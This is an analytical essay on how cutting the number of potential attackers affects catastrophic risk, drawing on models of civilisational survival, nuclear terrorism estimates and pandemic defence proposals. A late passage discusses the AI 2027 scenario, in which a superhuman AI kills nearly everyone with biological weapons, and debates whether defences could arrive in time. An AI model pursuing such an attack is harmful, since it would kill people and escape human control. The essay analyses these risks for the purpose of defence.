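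If ten thousand people each have a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median time until one succeeds is about 700 years, and the risk over a century is 9.5%. A tenfold cut in the number of people raises the median to 7,000 years and lowers the risk over a century to 1%.

| Yearly rate, EP | Median survival time | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years |
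|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 years | 99.995% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.1 | 7 years | 63% | 99.995% | about 100% |
| 0.01 | 69 years | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | 690 years | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

Each tenfold cut moves civilisation down one row of the table. The cut takes the most percentage points off the chance that civilisation ends over a period about 3.7 times the original median, when the expected number of attacks reaches 2.6. That period is about two and a half years for the thousand dangerous people and about 2,600 years for the ten thousand much less dangerous ones.

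### Counting geneticists

Few people have ever been able to end civilisation, but Sotos expects biotechnology to give this power to thousands or millions. To estimate E, the number of people who would have it, he counted the people who had published genetics papers listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, since they probably have some of the necessary skill.

Counting authors gives only a rough estimate of how many people are capable. A paper may list a statistician, a doctor who supplied blood samples and a professor who has not done laboratory work for years, while many skilled people in companies never publish. Righetti estimates that only about 20% of biology PhDs could make a known virus, and a disease that ended civilisation would presumably be harder to make, which suggests that the count is too high. If only one author in ten were capable, the true median would be ten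 times as long as the calculated one.

P depends on psychology and society, and no database records it, so Sotos had to assume values. Even the optimistic ones gave a median survival time of decades to centuries. A median of 50 years means civilisation has about a 1.4% chance of ending each year, and a median of 500 years means about a 0.14% chance. If 100,000 people were capable, each would need a yearly chance of about one in 7 million of ending civilisation to give the shorter median, and about one in 72 million to give the longer.

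### Cooper's model and the missing aliens

The idea that one person with a laboratory could end a civilisation has also been used to explain why astronomers have found no alien civilisations. The galaxy seems to contain many habitable planets but shows no sign of alien technology, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, argues that any species able to build spacecraft also has computers and will almost immediately use them to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a disease that kills everyone.

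Sotos generalises this model to any technology that could end a civilisation, and lets the number of capable actors be much smaller than the population. He reports that Cooper assumed ten billion people, each with a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a disease with 50% mortality, and calculated that a civilisation would last about 8,000 years.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. They imply 1,000 releases a year, or eight million in 8,000 years. A civilisation could hardly survive millions of epidemics that each killed half the population. If any one release would end civilisation, the median survival time would be six hours, and a tenfold cut would extend it to two and a half days.

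The figures would be consistent if each release halved the remaining population, the population never recovered, and fewer people meant fewer releases. The first halving would take about nine hours on average, and each later one would take twice as long as the one before. After about 8,400 years, some 1,200 people would be left. But the population would have fallen below 100 million within seven weeks, so the 8,000 years would be how long the last humans survived, mostly after their civilisation had collapsed.

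Sotos also applies his model to many civilisations at once. Half survive one median survival time, a quarter survive two, and only one in 10^24 survives eighty, which is far fewer than one per galaxy. He considers this severe enough to be the "Great Filter", Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops almost all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads through space.

This result is very sensitive to E because E is in the exponent. If every civilisation had a tenth as many capable actors, the same period would cover only eight median survival times, and one civilisation in 256 would survive it. The explanation also works only if the danger continues in every civilisation. If one civilisation in a million found a lasting defence, about one in a million would survive, far more than one in 10^24.

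### What the extra years are worth

If nothing ever ends the danger, a tenfold cut only postpones the catastrophe, but the delay can still be valuable. At a yearly rate of 1, the cut extends the average survival time from one year to ten, which gives billions of people nine more years of life.

The cut helps much more if those years give researchers time to develop a permanent defence. Suppose this takes exactly 30 years and the defence then ends the danger completely. If the yearly rate is 0.1, civilisation has a 5% chance of lasting that long. A tenfold cut raises this to 74%, and the gain is permanent.

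Nobody knows the date in advance, so it may be more realistic to give the defence a constant chance d of arriving each year. The chance that it arrives before the catastrophe is then

d/(d + EP).

The odds of this are d to EP, so a tenfold cut in E multiplies them by exactly ten. The table uses an average wait of 30 years for the defence.

| Yearly rate, EP | Chance that the defence comes first | After a tenfold cut in E |
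|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 77% |
| 0.01 | 77% | 97% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 99.7% |

At a yearly rate of 1, the cut barely affects the risk over a century, but it raises the chance of permanent safety by 22 percentage points. Much of that gain comes from the possibility that the defence arrives early. If the defence always took 30 years to arrive, the chance of permanent safety after the cut would be only 5%.

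A danger that fades has a similar effect. If the yearly rate starts at 0.1 and falls by 5% a year, the expected number of attacks over all future time is only two. Civilisation then has a 14% chance of escaping every attack, and a tenfold cut at the start raises this to 82%.

Delay is dangerous when the median survival time is short. With a yearly rate of 0.1, a government that took ten years to make the cut would face a 63% chance of catastrophe before it finished. Civilisation might be lucky and survive those ten years, but it would be no safer than before. Its median remaining survival time would still be seven years without the cut and seventy with it.

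### Growth uses up the gain

So far E has been constant, but the number of capable people tends to grow as equipment gets cheaper and knowledge spreads. Suppose E grows at a steady rate g, so that it is multiplied by e^(gy) in y years. The expected number of attacks up to year y is then EP × (e^(gy) − 1)/g, with E at its starting value. Setting this equal to ln 2 gives the median:

ln(1 + g × ln 2/(EP))/g.

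When EP is small compared with g, dividing E by ten increases the median by about ln(10)/g years, the time E takes to grow tenfold, instead of multiplying it by ten. The next table starts with ten thousand people who each have a one in ten million chance per year.

| E doubles every | Median survival time | After a tenfold cut | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 693 years | 6,931 years | 6,238 |
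| 20 years | 93 years | 158 years | 65 |
| 10 years | 56 years | 89 years | 33 |
| 5 years | 33 years | 50 years | 17 |

If the number of capable people doubles every five years, the original ten thousand become nearly a million by year 33. The tenfold cut delays this growth by only 17 years, even though it permanently keeps E at a tenth of what it would have been. To keep E constant, a government would have to make another tenfold cut every 17 years, or remove about 13% of capable people every year.

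Slowing the growth can do more good than a large cut. If E doubled every ten years instead of every five, the median would rise from 33 years to 56 without removing anyone already capable. A single technical advance can also suddenly cancel a cut. Righetti estimates that AI assistance multiplies the number of people able to engineer a virus by eleven.

If the danger is already very high, growth hardly matters, because the catastrophe usually comes before E has increased much. With a yearly rate of 1 that doubles every five years, the tenfold cut extends the median time to catastrophe from 0.7 years to 4.9, close to the seven years it would give without growth.

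Seventeen years can also be enough if a defence is on the way. Suppose ten thousand people are capable at first, their number doubles every five years, and a complete defence arrives in year 40. The chance that civilisation ends before then is 84%, and a tenfold cut in the number of capable people lowers it to 17%.

### Attacks that fail and attacks that warn

Sotos assumes that an actor who triggers the technology always ends civilisation, but a real attack could fail or do limited damage. If only a share s of attacks ended civilisation, the median survival time would be 0.7/(E × P × s), and the tenfold cut would still multiply it by ten.

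Righetti's model gives each capable biology PhD roughly a 1 in 17 million chance per year of causing an epidemic. For 100,000 such people, the median time to the first epidemic is about 115 years. But these epidemics kill 2.5 million people on average, or 0.03% of humanity, so the share that would end civilisation could be very small. If one in a hundred did, civilisation's median survival time would be about 11,500 years.

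Attacks that fall short also serve as warnings. Suppose that for every attack that ends civilisation, nine others do enough damage to alarm everyone, and that governments remove the danger at once after the first warning. Civilisation then has a 90% chance of surviving, which is the chance that a warning comes before a fatal attack. A tenfold cut in E makes warnings and fatal attacks rarer by the same factor, so it delays the outcome but leaves the chance of survival at 90%.

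Governments need time to respond. If they took ten years and the yearly rate of fatal attacks was 0.1, civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving the wait and a 33% chance of surviving overall. A tenfold cut in the number of capable attackers would raise those chances to 90% and 81%. So the cut is still useful when societies learn from disasters, mainly because it protects them while they act on what they have learned.

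Whether they do learn is uncertain. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* (Alfano, 2026) lists eight nuclear close calls between 1950 and 1995, including false alarms, explicit threats and high alerts. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was a very clear warning, but three of the eight incidents happened between 1979 and 1983. In several cases, someone prevented escalation by departing from official procedure. Alfano also cites Ćirković and colleagues, who argue that such records make the past look safer than it was because the worst catastrophes leave nobody to write them down.

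### Whether the yearly rate is constant

The median formula holds only if E and P stay the same for centuries. Alfano argues that the nuclear record contradicts a constant rate, because seven of the close calls happened in the 41 years up to 1991 and only one in the next 29.

The record is some evidence that the danger fell, but with only eight incidents it is not conclusive. Even if the incidents had been equally likely in every year, there would have been about a 9% chance of one or none after 1991.

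To calculate the yearly risk of nuclear war, Alfano raises the rate of known close calls to allow for incidents that remain secret, then multiplies it by the chance that a close call escalates. The escalation chances are assumptions, because no close call has led to a nuclear war. The next table gives three scenarios for the Cold War, and its last column shows the chance of avoiding nuclear war for all 41 years in each scenario.

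| Scenario | Share of close calls on record | Chance that one escalates | Yearly risk | Median time to a nuclear war | Chance of none in 41 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 60% | 0.4% | 0.11% | 609 years | 95% |
| Moderate | 50% | 1.1% | 0.38% | 184 years | 86% |
| Pessimistic | 33% | 3% | 1.6% | 45 years | 53% |

Alfano assumes, based mainly on judgement about how politics had changed, that the average risk after 1991 was about 29% of its Cold War level. In the moderate scenario, this extends the median from 184 years to about 640, even though the number of leaders able to start such a war did not shrink. P can evidently change a great deal while E stays the same, and P could rise again.

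The medians also measure the time to a nuclear war, which might not end civilisation, because many people could survive and rebuild. Alfano points out that a long loss of technology would look much like extinction to a distant astronomer, but the difference would matter greatly to the survivors.

Surviving the Cold War is only weak evidence about which scenario was right, because survival was more likely than not even in the pessimistic one, where the median is less than a tenth of the optimistic figure. For engineered diseases that could end civilisation, there is no comparable list of close calls from which to estimate P.

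## When nobody knows the chance per attacker

Estimates of the danger differ even more widely for nuclear terrorism than for engineered diseases. According to Downes and Hobbs, experts have put the yearly probability of an attack anywhere from one in three billion to more than one in two. If p is that uncertain, nobody can say where the world lies on the curve. But one can still average over the possible values of p, and the average usually favours a tenfold cut in the number of attackers.

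### What the nuclear estimates measure

Neither end of that range is a yearly figure. The upper end comes from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack was more likely than not within a decade. The lower end comes from the political scientist John Mueller. *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller 2010) gives it as the chance that a single attempt by a single group succeeds.

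The next table gives the main estimates in comparable terms. For Mueller's, it assumes six attempts in ten years, as in Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism.

| Estimate | Chance per year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Garwin, 2007 | 20% | 89% |
| Allison, 2004 | 7% | 51% |
| Bunn, 2006 | 3.4% | 29% |
| Average of 85 experts, 2004–2005 | 3.4% | 29% |
| Lewis, 2007 | about 2% | 18% |
| Mueller, higher figure | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 175,000 |
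| Mueller, lower figure | 1 in 5.8 billion | 1 in 580 million |

Jeffrey Lewis, who writes the blog Arms Control Wonk, thought the risk was about a tenth of Garwin's 20%. The average of 85 experts comes from a survey by Senator Richard Lugar. People have misquoted this average too. Mueller describes it as the chance of a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world, but a paper quoted in a compilation by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) describes it as the chance of an attack on the United States.

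The estimates still differ by a factor of about a billion, but without Mueller's they differ only tenfold. On each of the other estimates, a tenfold cut in the number of groups would remove most of the risk.

In his book, Allison called nuclear terrorism both inevitable on the current path and preventable, which critics thought was a contradiction. Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism: Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?*, answers them with a calculation by the investor Warren Buffett. If the chance of an attack is 10% a year, the chance of at least one within 50 years is 99.5%. At 1% a year, it is 39.5%. This works like a tenfold cut in the number of attackers, and it helps so much because even at 10% a year, only about five attacks are expected in 50 years.

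The years without an attack are some evidence against the higher estimates. Allison bet colleagues $51 to $49 that an attack would happen by the end of 2014, lost, and then gave odds of at least 51% for the decade to the end of 2024. He compares each decade to a toss of a slightly weighted coin, and argues that only a lifetime of quiet decades could prove the estimate wrong. The chance of the two quiet decades so far was 24% at Allison's odds and 98% at a risk of 1% a decade, so the lower estimate made this outcome about four times as likely. The evidence against Garwin's estimate of 20% a year is stronger, because it gave only a 2% chance of no attack between 2007 and 2024.

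### Mueller's twenty barriers

Mueller lists twenty barriers that a group must overcome to build a bomb from stolen uranium and use it. For example, it must find a badly guarded source, keep bribed insiders loyal, run a machine shop without making the neighbours suspicious, and set off a device it has never tested. If the group has a 50% chance of overcoming each barrier, its chance of overcoming all twenty is about one in a million. If its chance at each barrier is one in three, its overall chance is one in 3.5 billion.

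More attempts would not help the terrorists much. If they had a 50% chance of getting past each barrier, a hundred attempts would still have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one success, and Mueller finds it hard to imagine more than a dozen or so attempts.

In Bunn's model, an attempt has a 5.6% chance of success. A group facing Mueller's twenty barriers would have about the same chance if it overcame each one 87% of the time. So the huge gap between the two estimates comes from a fairly ordinary disagreement about whether a serious group usually gets past a typical barrier or fails at least half the time.

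Mueller's result also depends on the barriers being independent. He concedes that they may overlap a little, but says that even if his lower figure were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the chance would still be only one in 3.5 million. That allowance is too small if groups differ in competence. Suppose one group in a hundred overcomes each barrier 90% of the time, while the others do so 50% of the time. The average chance at the first barrier is still about 50%, but the chance that a random group overcomes all twenty is one in 820, about 1,300 times Mueller's higher figure. If the other groups overcome each barrier only a third of the time, the chance of overcoming all twenty is about four million times his lower figure.

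The National Academies describe the standard remedy, which is to estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. For example, a group that has stolen uranium and smuggled it across a border is probably better than most at keeping a workshop secret.

### Whether any number means anything

Downes and Hobbs think this exercise is mistaken. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes. For rarer events, analysts can use their judgement if they have similar events to compare. Nuclear terrorism has no good comparison, so Downes and Hobbs call it a "virtual risk", like an invasion by hostile aliens. More expertise would not help, because the data an expert would need do not exist. For example, Bunn's 20% chance that a group succeeds in buying material on the black market is based on two groups that tried and failed.

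They also point out that attackers adapt. When airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, which killed about as many people.

Even so, Downes and Hobbs see a use for models. If several experts put their own numbers into the same model, they can see exactly where they disagree and study that point further. Bunn had invited readers to do this. Where Bunn and Mueller differ, for example, research on smuggling and other criminal conspiracies might show how often such groups get past each kind of barrier. Similarly, the National Academies doubt that an overall probability is of much use for policy, but think risk analysis can help in comparing options.

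But a government must still decide how much to spend on reducing the number of groups, and any decision implies some view of the probability. Suppose an official gives Bunn's model a 10% chance of being right and otherwise believes Mueller. The average ten-year probability is then 2.9%, and a tenfold cut lowers it to 0.3%. The cut was worth roughly $100 billion a year on Bunn's figures, so it is worth about $10 billion a year to this official. Mueller's estimate is so small that its exact value hardly affects this result. The result depends heavily on the 10%, and Downes and Hobbs could fairly object that this is also a guess.

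### Averaging over six orders of magnitude

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses the same kind of averaging to explain why astronomers see no alien civilisations. In a simplified example, the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine uncertain factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in 10^43.

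When they instead repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty. Several factors may be low at once, and then even 100 billion stars are too few.

Cutting the number of stars tenfold is like cutting the number of attackers tenfold. With the middle values, the expected number of civilisations falls from 100 to 10, and at least one remains practically certain. With the full ranges, the chance of at least one falls from 79% to 55%.

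Suppose that the expected number of successful attacks in some period could be anything from 0.001 to 1,000, and that each order of magnitude is equally likely, so a value between 0.001 and 0.01 is as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. The average probability of at least one successful attack is then 54%, and a tenfold cut lowers it to 38%. The table compares these figures with the formula's results for two single values, the mean of the range (about 72) and its midpoint on the logarithmic scale (1).

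| Tenfold cuts | Average over the range | Using the mean, 72 | Using the midpoint, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | about 100% | 63% |
| One | 38% | 99.9% | 10% |
| Two | 21% | 52% | 1% |
| Three | 6% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Four | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

Someone who put the mean into the formula would conclude that the first cut does nothing, although it lowers the probability by 17 percentage points. The mean is high because of the top of the range. A value of 1,000 raises the mean far more than a value of 10 does, but an attack is practically certain with either. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions, which implies that the average chance of no attack is never lower than the chance calculated from the average number of attacks. Díaz, Serna and Martínez (2023) prove the theorem in a few lines in *Random Variables and Expectation (III)*. Using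 the midpoint instead overstates the benefit, because one cut then appears to remove 85% of the risk when it removes 31%.

If harm is additive, the mean is the right number to use, and the cut still removes 90% of the expected harm.

### Why each cut removes about the same amount

On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold cut moves the whole range down by one order of magnitude. The range from 0.001 to 1,000 becomes 0.0001 to 100. These two ranges share five of their six orders of magnitude, so only the ends can change the average. The range loses the part from 100 to 1,000, where an attack is certain, and gains the part from 0.0001 to 0.001, where an attack almost never happens. One sixth of the total weight has therefore moved from certain attack to almost no attack. For a range that covers D orders of magnitude,

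fall in the average probability ≈ 1/D.

The rule holds while the range extends well above and below one expected success. In the table, the first two cuts each remove 17 percentage points and the third removes 15. The fourth removes only 5, because by then the top of the range is one expected success and most of the risk is already gone.

The value of each tenfold cut falls slowly as uncertainty grows. If the expected number of successes could be anywhere from 0.001 to a million, a range of nine orders of magnitude, the first cut removes 11 percentage points. So not knowing p is a poor reason to call the cut useless, though a single cut probably won't remove 90% of the risk.

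Giving every order of magnitude the same weight is also an assumption, and strong evidence, such as a decade without an attack, should change it. Suppose the range from 0.001 to 1,000 described the expected number of attacks in a decade, and the decade passed without any. Values above about five would then be very unlikely. If nothing else had changed, the chance of an attack in the next decade would fall from 54% to 11%, and a tenfold cut would lower it to 1.5%. The cut would remove 86% of the remaining risk because the decade without an attack nearly rules out the cases in which the cut would have been useless.

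This reasoning requires that people were already capable during the quiet decade, so it works better for nuclear terrorism than for engineered epidemics.

### When all attackers succeed or fail together

Uncertainty can also come from one fact that decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose a method of attack works with probability q, and if it doesn't work, nobody can succeed. If it does work, each of N actors independently has a chance r of trying and succeeding. The overall attack probability is then

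q × [1 − (1 − r)^N].

This chance never exceeds q, however large N becomes. A risk can therefore level off far below 100%, as with computer worms that all use the same trick.

A 20% risk could come from many independent attackers who each have a small chance of success. A tenfold cut in their number would then lower the risk to 2.2%. The same 20% could also come from a method that has a 20% chance of working and that would lead to an expected hundred successful attacks if it did. The cut would then leave ten expected attacks if the method worked, so the risk would still be 20%. A second tenfold cut would lower it to 13%, and a third to 2%. A government can't tell from the 20% alone which case it faces. It has to ask whether the risk is no higher because few people would try or because the method may not work.

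In Bunn's example, a group that has nuclear material has a 40% chance of building a working bomb. The model applies this chance independently to each attempt, but the 40% might instead reflect doubt about whether any terrorist group could build one. The table shows the ten-year probability of an attack in both cases.

| Groups | Separate luck for each attempt | Either every group can build a bomb or none can |
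|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 100% | 40% |
| 20 | 97% | 40% |
| 2 | 29% | 23% |
| 0.2 on average | 3% | 3% |

Cutting the number of groups from 20 to 2 lowers the probability that at least one succeeds by 68 percentage points if their attempts are independent, but by only 17 points if all groups share the same limit. With one or two groups, the two assumptions give similar probabilities, because a second group rarely succeeds where the first has failed.

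Some of Mueller's barriers are also shared. If no badly guarded uranium exists anywhere, every group fails at the first barrier. Others, such as keeping a team loyal, depend mostly on the group. Real cases are probably a mixture, so the benefit of a cut would usually lie between the two columns.

### Uncertain p and unequal attackers

Attackers can also have different values of p, which has the opposite effect from uncertainty about a shared p. The next table shows this for two attackers whose average p is 10% in every row.

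| What is known about p | Chance that neither succeeds | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Both have 10% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 19% |
| One has 20%, the other 0% | 0.8 × 1 = 80% | 20% |
| Either both have 20% or both have 0%, equally likely | average of 64% and 100% = 82% | 18% |

The expected number of successes is 0.2 in every row. In the second row, two successes can't happen together, so at least one success is more likely. In the third row, successes come in pairs more often, so no success at all is more likely.

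Nedelman and Wallenius (1986), in *Bernoulli Trials, Poisson Trials, Surprising Variances, and Jensen's Inequality*, discuss a related result that many statisticians have found surprising. For a given average chance p, the number of successes varies most when every attacker has the same chance. Malva, Mendonça and colleagues show why with elementary algebra. The variance equals the expected number of successes minus the sum of the squared chances, and that sum is smallest when the chances are equal. If ten attackers have a 10% chance each, the variance is 0.9. If one is certain to succeed and the other nine have no chance, the variance is zero because there is always exactly one success.

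When many attackers each have a small chance of success, known differences between them barely change the chance that at least one succeeds, but uncertainty shared across all of them can greatly reduce it. Suppose a thousand attackers have an average chance of 0.1% each. If they are all alike, the chance of at least one success is 63.2%. If a hundred of them have a 1% chance and the rest have none, it is 63.4%. But if there is a 10% probability that all thousand have a 1% chance each, and a 90% probability that none has any chance, it is only 10%.

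In an intermediate case, nobody knows any individual's p, but learning one person's p would reveal nothing about the others'. The formula with the average p then gives exactly the right answer.

### Does any spread in P shorten survival?

Sotos claims that any spread in P, an actor's yearly chance of ending civilisation, makes survival less likely if the mean stays the same. If so, his short survival times would be a best case.

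That is correct for known differences between actors, though the effect is usually negligible. With ten thousand actors who each have a one in ten million chance of success per year, the median survival time is 693 years. If a tenth of them carried all of that danger, the median would be less than three hours shorter.

The claim is wrong when the uncertainty is about a P that everyone shares. Suppose the same ten thousand actors share a yearly chance of success that is equally likely to be 1.9 in ten million or 0.1 in ten million. The mean is still one in ten million, but the median survival time rises from 693 years to about 1,160. The chance of surviving 5,000 years rises from 0.7% to 30%, nearly all of it from the possibility that P is low.

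Sotos bases his claim on the exponent in the survival formula, (1 − P)^(Ey), being positive. But when P is uncertain, an exponent above one has the opposite effect, by Jensen's inequality, because a value of P below the mean raises the average chance of survival more than a value equally far above the mean lowers it.

The same mistake weakens his explanation for why we see no aliens, in which only one civilisation in 10^24 survives for eighty median survival times. If one civilisation in a thousand had a P a hundred times lower than the rest, about one in 1,700 of all civilisations would survive that long.

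## Defences that weaken every attack

The benefit of a tenfold cut in the number of attackers depends on each attacker's chance of success, which is often unknown. A defence that makes every successful attack a tenth as harmful removes 90% of the expected harm whatever that chance is. Such defences matter most if a capability spreads so widely that governments can't keep the number of attackers small.

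In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, forecast that within a decade, if current trends continued, tens of thousands of people would each be able to start a pandemic alone.

Esvelt estimated that about 30,000 people already had the laboratory skills. They could not yet start a new pandemic, because scientists had not identified a virus likely to cause one. But some researchers were looking for such viruses and planned to publish what they found. A single publication could therefore raise N from almost zero to many thousands.

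The forecast is about how many people could carry out an attack, and Esvelt does not estimate how many of them would try. He thinks there are over a thousand "zealots" who want mass death and would not be deterred by any threat, but that only a few have the skills or would acquire them. If 30,000 capable people made attempts at the rate Righetti assumes for biology PhDs, the chance that they would cause an epidemic within ten years would be about 2%. Esvelt says the worst outcome is not especially likely, but is so terrible that even a tiny chance of it is unacceptable.

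### Delay, detection and defence

Delay, one of three lines of policy Esvelt proposes, keeps N small. Governments would ban experiments that identify pandemic viruses, make laboratories insure themselves against catastrophes, and require every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen its orders. Esvelt expects universal screening to reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction equals two tenfold cuts, and would turn 20 expected successes into 0.2 and lower the chance of at least one from nearly 100% to 18%. The estimate depends on every supplier screening, because determined attackers would look for one that did not.

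Detection reduces the harm a successful attack does by giving people an earlier warning. Laboratories would routinely sequence the genetic material in wastewater and air from airports and aircraft, and look for sequences that are increasing exponentially. Esvelt estimates that this would cost a couple of billion dollars a year.

Workers who supply food, water, power, policing and healthcare would get comfortable respirators that they trust to protect them from infection, while others stayed at home. In the United States, these workers make up about a tenth of the population. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) explains that a society could collapse even if the actual risk to these workers was low, because fear might lead them to refuse to work. Better ventilation and germicidal lights would protect everyone else indoors without requiring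 any action from them.

Cleaner air can lower either p or the harm, depending on what counts as a success. In Righetti's model, stopping an outbreak after a hundred deaths lowers p, because an outbreak that small does not count as an epidemic. If every deliberate infection counted as a success, the same defence would lower the harm instead.

### Cutting the number, the chance or the harm

Suppose that a successful attack would kill 100 million people and that further successes would add nothing. The table compares three tenfold cuts.

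| Policy | Expected deaths with 20 expected successes | Expected deaths with 0.05 expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 4.9 million |
| Tenfold cut in N | 86 million | 0.5 million |
| Tenfold cut in p | 86 million | 0.5 million |
| Tenfold cut in harm per success | 10 million | 0.5 million |

With 20 expected successes, a tenfold cut in the number of attackers (N) or in each attacker's chance of success (p) leaves two. The probability of at least one success falls only from about 100% to 86%, so expected harm falls by about 14%. A tenfold cut in the harm per success lowers expected harm by 90%. With 0.05 expected successes, each of the three cuts lowers expected harm by about 90%, so a government can choose the cheapest.

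Saturation therefore limits the benefit of guards and filters that make each attack ten times less likely to succeed, just as it limits the benefit of arrests. With 20 expected successes, a hundredfold cut in p would lower expected deaths to 18 million, and a thousandfold cut would lower them to 2 million. Defence escapes saturation when it limits damage or lowers p by several factors of ten.

One argument for investing in defences is that controls on a cheap capability will eventually fail. This argument is strong for defences that limit damage, but much weaker for those that only make each attacker somewhat less likely to succeed.

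The distinction disappears when harm is additive. In the ransomware example, lowering the success rate from 6.4% to 0.64% would save victims about $92 million a year, as much as removing nine of the ten gangs.

When the size of attacks varies, making them all smaller can be better than making them rarer. Under the power law for terrorist attacks, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about 25 times rarer. If better protection cut every death toll tenfold, only an attack that would otherwise have killed 27,490 people could still kill 2,749. The forecast chance of an attack the size of September 11 within ten years would fall from 47% to 2.5%. Cutting the number of attacks tenfold would lower it only to 6%.

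### Buterin's case for decentralised defence

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive accelerationism (d/acc), which means developing defensive technologies faster than dangerous ones and choosing defences that don't concentrate power.

*d/acc* (2025), which Buterin wrote a year later, makes the political argument most clearly. It argues that free and decentralised societies do well when defence is easy. When attack is easy, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector who may never give up power. Buterin wants to avoid protection of the kind in Bostrom's scenario of tags with cameras and microphones, partly because the authority in charge can itself be the danger. For example, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air, and governments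 tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

Buterin also supports controls. He would make people liable for damage done with AI, and if that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. But he expects anything that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years, so controls only delay attackers, and defences have to be ready when the delay ends.

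He illustrates the goal with a story set in 2042. Monitoring detects a new virus early, and air filters in most buildings already slow its spread. Pocket testers warn people when the virus is in the air. Only about 60% of people follow the advice to wear a mask or stay at home, but that is enough to end the outbreak in two months. Such a defence can work even when many people ignore the advice. By contrast, if a government tries to keep a dangerous capability from ten thousand people who would all use it, even 99.9% success leaves ten attackers.

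In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Buterin applies the idea to a single, extremely capable attacker, in a scenario where a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. With only one attacker, N cannot be cut tenfold, so safety depends on preventing that attacker from existing or on surviving it. Buterin argues that cleaner air, rapid testing and stronger immune defences would make a complete victory for the AI much less likely. These defences would not have to work perfectly, since a high chance that the attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a lot of power to lose.

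Deterrence of this kind lowers p by discouraging attempts. It should also work on states, but not on Esvelt's zealots, who would attack even if they expected to kill only a tenth as many people.

Buterin wants defences that "armor the sheep" rather than ones that "hunt down all the wolves". He still thinks slowing the development of superhuman AI is good, and he calls his own arguments speculative.

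### How much protection is enough

Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, immediately telling people when they are infected could cut it another threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system could cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together these would cut the spread 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading.

The size of this factor is crucial, because a weak defence against an epidemic achieves surprisingly little. Let R be the number of people whom each infected person infects when nobody is immune. Gopal and colleagues put it at about 2.8 for the first Covid virus and 3.5 to 6 for smallpox. In the simplest model of an epidemic, where nobody changes their behaviour and no vaccine arrives, the share z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies

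z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

A person stays healthy only if every exposure fails to infect them, so this curve flattens in the same way as the curve for the overall attack probability. The table starts with a disease as contagious as the upper estimate for smallpox.

| Cut in transmission | R | Share of people eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 99.7% |
| Twofold | 3 | 94% |
| Fourfold | 1.5 | 58% |
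| Tenfold | 0.6 | almost none |

Halving transmission spares only about 6% of the population. A tenfold cut brings R below 1, so the outbreak shrinks with each round of infection and ends after about two and a half cases for every person infected at the start. In practice, halving transmission would help more than the table suggests, because a slower epidemic leaves more time to make vaccines.

Buterin's factor of 18 would be more than enough against this disease, but it is based on rough guesses. If the three factors were 2, 1.5 and 1.2, transmission would fall only 3.6-fold, and about two thirds of the population would still catch the disease. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the measures don't overlap, but someone isolating at home gains little from clean air at the office.

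### Whether the defences would come in time

AI safety researchers raised the objection Buterin found most compelling, which is that societies could build all these defences in half a century, but superhuman AI may be only a few years away. Buterin accepts that many of the defences are unrealistic on a short timescale in today's world, but answers that the AI 2027 scenario assumes extremely fast technological progress. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can install filters and lamps.

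Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote that scenario, replied to the essay on the forum LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He agrees that more time would help defenders, and that armour is better than hunting when both are possible, but armour isn't always feasible. Societies catch murderers, for example, because giving everyone body armour would be impractical. He also fears that defenders whose AI was six months behind the attacker's would lose. Tom Davidson replied that six months might not matter much, because building physical infrastructure takes years and an AI takeover would too.

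Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, doubted in the same discussion that anyone builds such defences in advance. Even Covid did not lead to massive investment in fast protection against the next pandemic.​​

Yudkowsky's objection probably deserves more weight than doubts about the technology, because most of the defences Esvelt describes need money and testing more than scientific breakthroughs.

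Medical defences are also slow. An American plan from before 2023 called for vaccines to be widely available within 130 days of sequencing a new virus. Gopal and colleagues point out that the Omicron variant of Covid infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days. A late defence can still greatly reduce the harm, as vaccines did in 2021, when they saved an estimated 20 million lives. But it can't keep essential workers safe in the first months. Some diseases, such as HIV, still have no vaccine after decades of research.

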